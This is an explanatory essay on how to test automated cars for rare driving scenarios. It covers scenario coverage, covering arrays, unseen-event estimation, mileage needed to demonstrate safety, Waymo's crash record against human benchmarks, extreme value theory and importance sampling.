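*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that tests with scripted vehicles can miss. An automated car avoids a vehicle that follows a script. When a second automated car replaces that vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two cars collide because of how they react to each other. The team's software searches for scenes that produce many different interactions with as few cars as possible. It counts an interaction when another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign probably caused a car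 to change its planned path. Cavaleri and colleagues acknowledge that the number of combinations grows even faster with several automated cars.

The useful tests also change with the software. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. A later version of the software keeps a larger safety distance, so it never attempts the lane change. The same starting conditions no longer test lane changes, and the engineers need a new test to find out whether the later version changes lanes safely.

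### New combinations of familiar things

A list can also fail because it leaves out the parameter that distinguishes two situations. Koopman gives the example of two stop signs, one on a fixed post with a pedestrian leaning on it and the other held by a construction worker. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so an engineer could test each of these items, and every pair of them, without finding out whether the car can tell the scenes apart. The distinguishing feature is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Unless someone has made that a parameter, tests on the existing parameters will cover it only by chance.

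A car could use other clues, but Koopman explains why each is unreliable. The worker is probably wearing a high-visibility jacket, but might not be. The roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map would show the permanent signs, but maps contain mistakes and some cars don't have one.

Koopman's school examples have the same structure. Drivers must stay stopped when someone holds out a stop paddle, but not when it hangs loosely at that person's side. A stop sign on the side of a school bus counts only when it is extended. If a pupil wears a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, the car needs to see a child and ignore the sign. Other cases depend on local knowledge. He mentions students who race across a busy road from their bus because a university class is about to start. The bus, the students and the road are all ordinary, but a driver who knew the timetable would slow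 down.

Koopman concludes that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases. He supports this with examples rather than a count, and the examples cannot show how much of the total risk comes from such combinations. They do show that a complete list of objects would not cover every situation.

### Testing pairs and triples

One way to make the numbers manageable is to stop asking for every combination. Take three factors with two values each: day or night, dry or wet, adult or child. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

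| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Adult |

Engineers call such a set a covering array. This one is a two-way array because it covers every pair of values. It does not include the three-value combination of a child on a wet road at night.

The savings are much larger in the crossing example. Its ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values, for a total of 4,500. One test covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 100 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering all six-way combinations takes at least a million. At one second per test, 1,000 tests take about 17 minutes and a million take less than 12 days. Actual arrays are usually somewhat larger than these minimums because the combinations don't fit together perfectly.

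Whether this is good enough depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and that nearly all involved no more than six. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) cite similar evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of failures. They add random tests because a fault might need more factors than the array covers.

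The evidence from driving software is thinner. In *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing*, Kluck, Wotawa and colleagues (2021) examined two automatic emergency braking systems and found that producing critical scenarios with high probability required interactions of at least four parameters. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* quotes a 2023 comparison by Kluck, Li, Tao and Wotawa in which three-way tests found every type of fault on their list, while random and search-based testing did not always do so. NIST also describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a combination of four factors, which an array of all triples could have missed: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

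*ComOpT* (2021), a tool that tests combinations of categories, found simulated scenes in which Baidu's Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians, and others in which it could not make a simple right turn. *WM-Cov* (2026) also uses pairs to score how thorough a set of simulated tests is, on the grounds that driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour.

However, the rule about six factors came from software with separate, well-defined inputs. A camera image contains millions of pixel values, and "brightness" is an engineer's summary of them. Two images with the same brightness, rainfall and van could differ in a reflection that causes the network to make an error. A covering array tests combinations of these summaries, so it provides strong evidence about the factors it includes but weak evidence about anything else. NIST calls testing systems that contain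 neural networks an unsolved problem.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Instead of inventing scenarios, engineers can collect them on the road and ask whether they have seen every kind. This resembles a collector trying to complete a set of football stickers. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely kinds of event, and a car has already met $k$ of them. The chance that the next event is new is $(N-k)/N$, so the average wait for a new kind is $N/(N-k)$ events. Adding up all the waits gives

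$$N\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If there are 1,000 kinds, seeing them all takes about 7,500 encounters. The first 500 take only about 700, while the last one alone takes 1,000.

Some kinds of event are more likely than others, and nobody knows how many kinds there are. To deal with this, Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary kind that has not yet appeared, give it a probability $p$, and calculate how many samples it would take to see every kind, including the imaginary one. When that kind is much rarer than the others, the answer depends almost entirely on $p$. The chance of missing it in $S$ independent samples is $(1-p)^S$, which falls to 5% when $S$ is about $3/p$. Their simulations mostly match this estimate. At 95% confidence, seeing every kind takes about 3,000 samples if the imaginary one makes up one in 1,000 events, about 30,000 if it makes up one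 in 10,000, and 300,000 or slightly more if it makes up one in 100,000. In one set of frequencies that already contained 15 very rare kinds, the 3,000 figure rose to 46,000 because the collector had to find those too.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that they invented three of their four sets of frequencies and that their calculation assumes the samples are independent. More driving in flat country is also unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains, even if it provides as many samples as the formula requires.

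It is also hard to decide what counts as one kind of scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025), a study with the carmaker Audi, applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network grouped three-second scenes into categories, and the team varied how many it could use. The chance of finding an unseen category fell to one in 1,000 after 3,853 samples with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. The same 9,841 training scenes would therefore pass as complete with 64 categories and fail with 128. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. They also made lane changes about as common as staying in lane when they balanced the data, so the frequencies do not match those on the motorway.

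The sticker calculation also treats rare kinds of event one at a time. If 100,000 kinds each have a probability of one in a million, together they make up 10% of all encounters. But a search aimed at one-in-100,000 events would not have a good chance of finding any particular kind.

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses the total directly. If a car has recorded $n$ events, and $f_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once, then

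$$P(\text{next event is a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because an event picked at random from the records would have been new to the rest only if its kind appeared once, and the share of such events is $f_1/n$. If 300 kinds had each appeared once in 10,000 events, about 3% of future events would be of a new kind. In the example with 100,000 very rare kinds, 300,000 events would typically include about 22,000 kinds seen exactly once, giving an estimate of 7.4%, or roughly one new event in 14. Yet 300,000 events are very likely to include any given kind that has a probability of one in 100,000.

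Good–Turing estimation is more informative here than the sticker calculation because it doesn't require anyone to guess how many kinds of event exist. But it still depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds and on the car continuing to drive in the same conditions. It also can't predict what the new events will be or whether they will be dangerous.

### Naming scenarios by their meaning

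In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), writing for the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, argue that the tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". They mean describing scenarios in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", so that one name covers all the variations in speed, distance and light. Their other examples include pedestrians spilling out of a bus and an aeroplane on the road.

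Several points support this. The 10 billion crossings in the earlier example share one description, and a person who has learned to watch for feet under a parked van doesn't need to practise each one. The phrase "worker holding a stop sign" expresses the relation that separates Koopman's two signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the failures of a particular model, so they don't need to name everything that could happen on a road. Mobileye's tool, Meteor, proposes a description of what went wrong, then looks for similar scenes to check whether the model fails there too.

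Combining names also produces a very large number of scenarios, though. As an illustration, a vocabulary of 200 objects, 50 actions, 50 places and 20 conditions would produce 10 million descriptions. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that a comprehensive vocabulary yields a large number of functional scenarios. Many would be absurd or harmless, but a person or a program has to work out which. In mathematics, a collection is enumerable if its members can be put in a list, even an endless one, as the whole numbers can. A safety case also needs the list to be short enough to work through, and some reason to believe that nothing important is missing.

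The bigger difficulty is how Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define an error worth fixing. They call an error reproducible if it belongs to a scenario that the tool can name, and they treat some other failures as bad luck, such as a single odd frame that would not recur. This sensibly avoids retraining a model on every mislabelled image, but a failure whose cause the tool cannot name could also look like bad luck. The same could happen with a failure that depends on an unusual mixture of glare, road slope and clothing, if the database holds no similar scenes. The tool can generate extra examples only once it has a correct description. If many such failures each happen only once, they could carry substantial risk without ever appearing on the list.

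A familiar name such as "roadworks" can also cover more variety than it seems to. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities into 2,201 simulated scenes and tested several planning programs in them. The programs received the positions of surrounding objects, so faulty perception could not explain the results. The best program, which combined a learned planner with hand-written safety rules, scored 59.7 out of 100 when the other traffic could react. The best purely learned one scored 40.3. The main difficulty was the temporary layouts, which often required a lane change that the programs failed to make.

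These were research programs trained on ordinary driving, so their scores do not measure what a commercial driverless taxi can do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua could fairly reply that naming a class is only their first step, to be followed by training on many variations. But the result counts against treating "roadworks" as a single item. The programs would need training on many kinds of layout, and someone would have to decide when they had been trained on enough.

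### Who decides that the list is complete?

Regulators face the same question when they approve a car for sale. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a proposed framework for approving automated systems in which the test scenarios must adequately cover the operational design domain. It proposes ways to measure whether scenarios from driving data do so. An assessor could use these measures to find an obvious gap, such as a night-time service with few night-time tests. Roßberg and colleagues object that the approach relies on tags that experts define in advance, so it cannot detect a scenario that the tags don't describe.

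Neurohr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about experts in general. Systematic methods can narrow the gap between what experts list and what matters on the road, but cannot guarantee to close it. Data have a different weakness, since somebody has to choose where to record and what to measure. Even a complete list could go out of date before the car reached the road, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic laws change, and human drivers may start behaving differently around automated cars. Neurohr and colleagues therefore consider it unavoidable to monitor the cars and update the list for as long as the cars are in service.

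The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) takes incomplete lists for granted. It covers functional insufficiencies like the one that Morrison complained about in his letter to developers. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the system:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops smoothly | Tests show that the car brakes too late for a pedestrian behind a van in heavy rain |
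| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested a pedestrian in a carnival costume, but the car would stop | The car would hit a pedestrian in a combination of conditions that nobody has considered |

Engineers can reduce the known hazardous area by improving the system or by restricting its operational design domain, for example by suspending service in heavy rain. To reduce the unknown hazardous area, they first have to find the scenarios in it through random simulation, long test drives and reports from cars in service. Each scenario they find moves into the known hazardous area.

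ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that every hazardous scenario, known or unknown, has been eliminated. This is more realistic than requiring a complete list, but such evidence is hard to produce for scenarios that nobody has identified. For example, a company might use Good–Turing estimation to predict that 3% of encounters will be of a new kind. If one in 10,000 of those ended in an injury, there would be three injuries per million encounters. If one in a million did, there would be three per 100 million. The estimate would be 3% in both cases, so the company would also need evidence about how its cars cope with unfamiliar events.

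## How many miles would show that a car is safe in rare events?

A car's record on public roads is the most direct evidence of how it handles unfamiliar events. A company can count crashes without first listing the situations that cause them. If the count stays low over enough miles, the car must be handling most of what it encounters. But deaths are so rare that even a dangerous car could drive a long way before killing anyone.

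### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a fleet has $r$ deaths per mile on average, and each mile is independent of the others. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, we need a distance of $n$ miles that a fleet with a rate of $r$ would have only a 5% chance of driving without a death. As in the search for unseen kinds of event, the answer is about three divided by the rate:

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad \text{when} \quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

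In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also asked two harder questions, since a real fleet will have some crashes and its owners will want to show that it is better than human drivers. Their answers were as follows:

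| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if the fleet has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

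The figures for a 20% improvement come from the formula

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ is the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take enormous distances to detect. A fleet with a death rate only 5% below the human one would need 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

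Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release, and that developers would need other methods, such as simulation. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* still cited their calculation in December 2025, as a reason to look beyond side-by-side comparisons with human drivers.

The table's figures run to billions of miles mostly because they assume the car is only slightly safer than a human driver. For a much safer car, the formula can give an impossible answer. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, the formula would give about 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed for a fleet with no deaths at all. This happens because the formula approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which works poorly for small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) made this objection to estimates from RAND,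 Mobileye and Volvo, and proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

An exact calculation shows that a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to pass the test, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million. A fleet that is 80% safer would have about an 87% chance of passing at 578 million miles, which is about a twentieth of 11 billion.

### What Waymo's record can show

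When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. In 2026, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its driverless total rose from about 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), to 271.3 million at the end of June. If it has kept up that pace, the total was around 360 million by early December. However, Waymo drove these miles while running a public taxi service, so they do not refute Kalra and Paddock's point about proving safety before release.

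The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. The earliest was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), a Tesla driver caused a pile-up that killed a 27-year-old man and his dog, and an empty Waymo was among the vehicles hit. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and landing in the road. In August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes, but a fair comparison with human drivers has to count them, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

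The table below compares Waymo's crash record up to June 2026 with the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. All the figures come from Waymo except those for fatal crashes.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
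| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Fatal crash | About 6 | 2 | Not quite |

The human benchmark is so much higher than three serious crashes that chance can't explain the difference. Allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The serious category includes deaths, so the San Francisco and Arizona crashes should account for two of the three.

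Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance. But that rate counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts every fatal crash that one of its cars is in. A fair human rate therefore has to count both vehicles when two human drivers crash into each other. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, or six over Waymo's distance.

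If the expected count for human drivers is six, they would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo's count of two just misses the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. If the expected count is three, two is unremarkable. Both calculations are rough because the human figures come from different years and a different mix of cities. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

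Teoh and colleagues also compared crash rates independently of Waymo. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and assessed whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo. Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

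Deciding what a reasonable person would report was subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree. Fifty million miles was also too few to assess rarer kinds of crash. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, which was compatible with a rate 62% below the human one or 3.7 times as high. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance. Waymo's later figures, based on more than five times the distance, show a clear reduction in cyclist injuries.

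None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors do not have to publish their mileage, so nobody can work out how often they crash. Tesla has released some totals, but even if its 2 million or so unsupervised miles included no deaths, they would show only that the death rate was below 150 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 100 times the national average.

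### The human side of the comparison

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The two teams adjusted their data differently. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues match human data to the vehicles, road types and places in Waymo's service. Waymo then weights these data towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without adding unreported crashes, and instead removed Waymo's minor crashes.

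This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found reductions of only 35% in crashes of all severities and about 76% in injury crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but Waymo does seem to have a lower crash rate than human drivers. Its overall rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49, even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo.

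Both benchmarks describe the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of US fatal crashes. Removing those deaths but keeping all the miles would lower the 2013 rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the distance a fleet must drive without a death to about 466 million miles. Some of those crashes would have happened anyway, so this is only a rough guide to sober driving. Still, it is reasonable to ask a taxi company to do better than an average that includes drunk drivers.

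The average death rate also changes over time. At the rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, the number of miles needed rises from 275 million to 294 million.

Waymo's cars do not drive everywhere people do, either. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They could not adjust for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

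Empty cars also make injuries less likely. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 81% of the crashes in which the Waymo was empty caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those in which it was carrying someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Given the airbag data, empty seats probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

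The comparison can also leave out a crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash in which a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. The Waymo stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

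Waymo's comparison would leave this crash out because it excludes freeways and covers only crashes in which something hits a Waymo. Police records have a similar gap for human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. But leaving these crashes out may favour a driverless fleet if its cars stop in awkward places more often than people do. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found only two in which nothing hit the Waymo, so including such crashes would probably not change the overall result much.

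### A thousand hazards or a million

A low crash rate shows how the car performs now, but engineers also want to know how quickly it will improve as they fix the problems it encounters. That depends on how the remaining risk is divided among different problems.

Imagine that a car fails whenever it meets a hazard it has not met before. Its engineers then fix that hazard perfectly and without introducing a new fault. In one version of the world there are 1,000 hazards, each of which the car meets on average once in a million miles. In another there are a million hazards, each of which it meets once in a billion miles. The total risk at the start is the same in both:

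$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-3} \text{ failures per mile}$$

The car fails about once every 1,000 miles. A hazard with a probability of $p$ per mile remains unmet after $M$ miles with probability $e^{-pM}$, so this is also the share of the risk that remains. After 10 million miles, the shares are

$$e^{-10^{-6}\times 10^{7}} = e^{-10} \approx 0.005\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-10^{-9}\times 10^{7}} = e^{-0.01} \approx 99\%$$

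With 1,000 hazards, there is about a 4% chance that any are left. With a million, the engineers have fixed nearly 10,000, ten times as many as with 1,000 hazards, but have removed only 1% of the risk. They would have to drive 693 million miles to halve the risk and 4.6 billion to remove 99% of it.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman argues that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent a company from reaching acceptable safety if it only drives, fails and fixes what failed. He calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. He recommends using recorded data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and he thinks cars need a way to detect when they are facing a surprise.

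This limit is not strictly fixed, because a bigger fleet can find rarer hazards, though there may always be even rarer ones left. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week could remove half the risk from the million hazards in a little over three years. If there were instead a billion hazards, each at $10^{-12}$ per mile, the same miles would remove less than a tenth of 1% of the risk.

The strongest objection is that real fixes often cover more than one hazard. If each fix in the world with a million hazards also removed 99 similar ones, the car would meet a member of any given group of 100 once every 10 million miles on average, and only about 37% of the risk would remain after 10 million miles. If each fix covered 1,000 hazards, the risk would fall as quickly as in the world with 1,000 hazards. How far a fix generalises therefore matters as much as how many miles the fleet drives. Waymo's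 falling crash rate suggests that its fixes generalise fairly well, but it can't show how much risk remains from the rarest hazards.

Liu and Feng, who consider the tail's shape inessential, could reply that even a short list of hazards is a problem if all of them are rare. If there were just ten hazards, each with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per mile, a car would have a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without meeting any of them.

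They are right about how many miles it takes to measure a crash rate. The $3/r$ formula depends on the total rate, not on how many kinds of event make it up, so the worlds with 1,000 and a million hazards would need the same number of miles. They are also right that improvement makes the problem worse, since a safer car meets fewer of the events it needs to learn from. But Koopman is right that the tail's shape matters to a company that wants to predict what another 10 million miles of fixes will achieve. Depending on that shape, the fixes could remove nearly all of the car's failures or almost none, even if its failure rate on the first day were the same.

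Engineers can get some idea of whether a car faces 1,000 hazards or a million by watching whether new kinds of failure become less frequent. The rate of new kinds would fall by 63% in the first million miles if there were 1,000 hazards, but would hardly change if there were a million.

### From past miles to future ones

All these calculations assume that the next mile will be similar to the miles already driven. Software updates weaken that assumption. Waymo combines the records of all its software versions because each version alone would have too little data. Recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so quickly, but the current version may have driven only a small share of them.

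If a software version lasted six weeks, for example, it would cover about 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about five serious-injury crashes and half a fatal crash on Waymo's benchmark. A record with no serious-injury crashes would therefore be some evidence that the version has fewer of them than human drivers do. But a version could double the risk of death and probably be replaced before anyone noticed. Most updates presumably make the car safer, but the record of earlier versions can't prove that a particular update did.

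New cities cause a similar problem. Waymo operates in 15 cities, but the 271.3 million miles come from five areas, and the evidence is much stronger in some of those areas than in others. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so it lists a 100% reduction for both. Human drivers would be expected to have about ten such crashes over the 67 million miles Waymo's cars had driven in Los Angeles, and about two over the 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Over the Atlanta distance, human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time.

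Early results can also make a car look less safe than it is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', but that rate came from two crashes in roughly half a million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its injury-crash rate was 84% below its human benchmark.

Crashes may also be correlated. Waymo calculates its margins of error with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. That is reasonable when other drivers' unrelated mistakes cause most of the crashes. But cars in a driverless fleet share software, so a fault that only appears in freezing fog, for example, could affect hundreds of them on the same morning, whereas human drivers in that fog wouldn't all make the same mistake.

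Suppose deaths came in groups of ten because of faults like this. For a fleet to have an overall rate of $r$ deaths per mile, it would need only $r/10$ such disasters per mile. To be 95% confident that the death rate was below $r$, its owners would therefore need

$$\frac{3}{r/10} = \frac{30}{r}$$

miles without a disaster. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 2.75 billion miles instead of 275 million. Groups of ten are an extreme assumption, and a company could recall its cars after the first few crashes, which human drivers can't do. But a fleet could drive for years without meeting the conditions that trigger the fault, and its record would look just as good as that of a fleet without one.

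## Can crash risk be estimated without waiting for crashes?

A fleet may take years to meet the conditions that cause its worst crashes. But near misses happen far more often than crashes, and a simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand. Statisticians have developed methods that use both. Liu and Feng note that engineers have spent decades estimating the chance of rare failures in systems such as spacecraft computers. Xiao and colleagues' claim that conventional statistical methods can't model long-tail scenarios must also be judged against these methods.

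### Extending the curve from near misses to contact

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level. To estimate crash risk, analysts take the lowest time to collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the values from the most dangerous encounters, and extend it to zero, where the vehicles touch.

The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. Let $X$ be the time to collision with its sign reversed, so that larger values are more dangerous, and let $u$ be a threshold that only close encounters pass. The probability that such an encounter goes beyond the threshold by more than $y$ is

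$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how spread out the close encounters are, and $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at $\sigma/|\xi|$ beyond the threshold.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, fitted this curve to simulated traffic at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. At the junction with the most crashes, the threshold was 0.8 seconds, $\sigma$ was 0.21 and $\xi$ was −0.15. Contact is 0.8 seconds beyond the threshold, so the chance that a close encounter ends in a crash is

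$$\left(1-0.15\times\frac{0.8}{0.21}\right)^{1/0.15}\approx 0.0035$$

or about one in 280. If the junction had two such encounters a day (an illustrative figure), it would have about 2.6 crashes a year.

The estimated crash probability is very sensitive to the fit. Changing $\xi$ from −0.15 to −0.20 cuts it by more than three quarters. At another of the Leeds junctions, the fitted tail stopped at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, which implied that crashes were impossible, although the police had recorded two there in three years.

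The study compared two kinds of simulated driver. One followed fixed rules, and its near misses were too unnatural to give any usable prediction. The other was a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. The team used this model to simulate five separate hours at each junction, made a prediction from each hour and averaged the predictions. At all five junctions, the average fell within the 95% range for the true crash rate, based on police records from 2021 to 2023. When the team pooled the five hours before fitting the curve, the prediction fell within that range at three of the five junctions.

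This result is weaker than it sounds because the junctions had only 17 crashes in total over those three years, which made the ranges wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The formula that converts the probability into crashes per year also leaves out the number of close encounters in each simulated period, which the standard method would include.

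Counting the simulated crashes directly worked far worse. At the junction with the most real crashes, the simulated drivers crashed 27 times in five hours. That scales to 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. Liu, Prato and Markkula think the training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model learned to imitate only the near misses.

Extrapolation assumes that a crash is a slightly more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a driver brakes late, because braking even later would have caused a crash. It is much less plausible when a car fails to perceive something. Suppose a car detects 99,999 out of 100,000 pedestrians and brakes gently for each of them, but doesn't detect the last one and hits them. Its safety margins before the collision would all have been comfortable, and no curve fitted to those margins could predict the collision.

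### Making danger common and correcting for it

Importance sampling doesn't need crashes to resemble near misses. Testers make dangerous events more frequent in simulation, then give each crash a smaller weight to compensate. If an encounter $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated crash probability after $n$ tests is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

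The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the van ahead brakes violently in one encounter in 10,000, the car hits it in a tenth of those cases, and the car never hits it otherwise. The true crash probability is one in 100,000, and a million ordinary simulations would produce about ten crashes. Now make the van brake violently in half of all tests. A thousand tests would produce about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and

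$$\frac{50\times 0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00001$$

This estimate is correct, and it is more precise than the one from a million ordinary simulations because it is based on 50 crashes instead of ten.

The method is unbiased only if the test can produce every encounter that could end in a crash. Testers can draw some tests from ordinary traffic in case they are wrong about which encounters are dangerous. DNV, a company that certifies industrial safety, calls this a defensive mixture in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and applies it to adaptive cruise control and a drone.

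Real traffic involves many more choices than whether one van brakes. Imagine that the encounter also includes $d$ choices that have nothing to do with the crash, such as whether a distant car drifts slightly left or right. Each is a coin toss in ordinary traffic, but the test traffic drifts left 60% of the time. Every choice now contributes its own likelihood ratio, either 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4, and the weights multiply. Their average stays at 1, but the average of their squares, which determines the variance, is

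$$\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.6}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.4}\right)^{d}\approx 1.042^{\,d}$$

With ten choices this is 1.5, which does little harm. With 100 choices it is 59, so testers would need about 60 times as many tests for the same precision. Beyond about 210 choices, the thousandfold advantage is gone and ordinary simulation would be more efficient. Eight nearby vehicles that each choose an action ten times a second make 800 choices in ten seconds.

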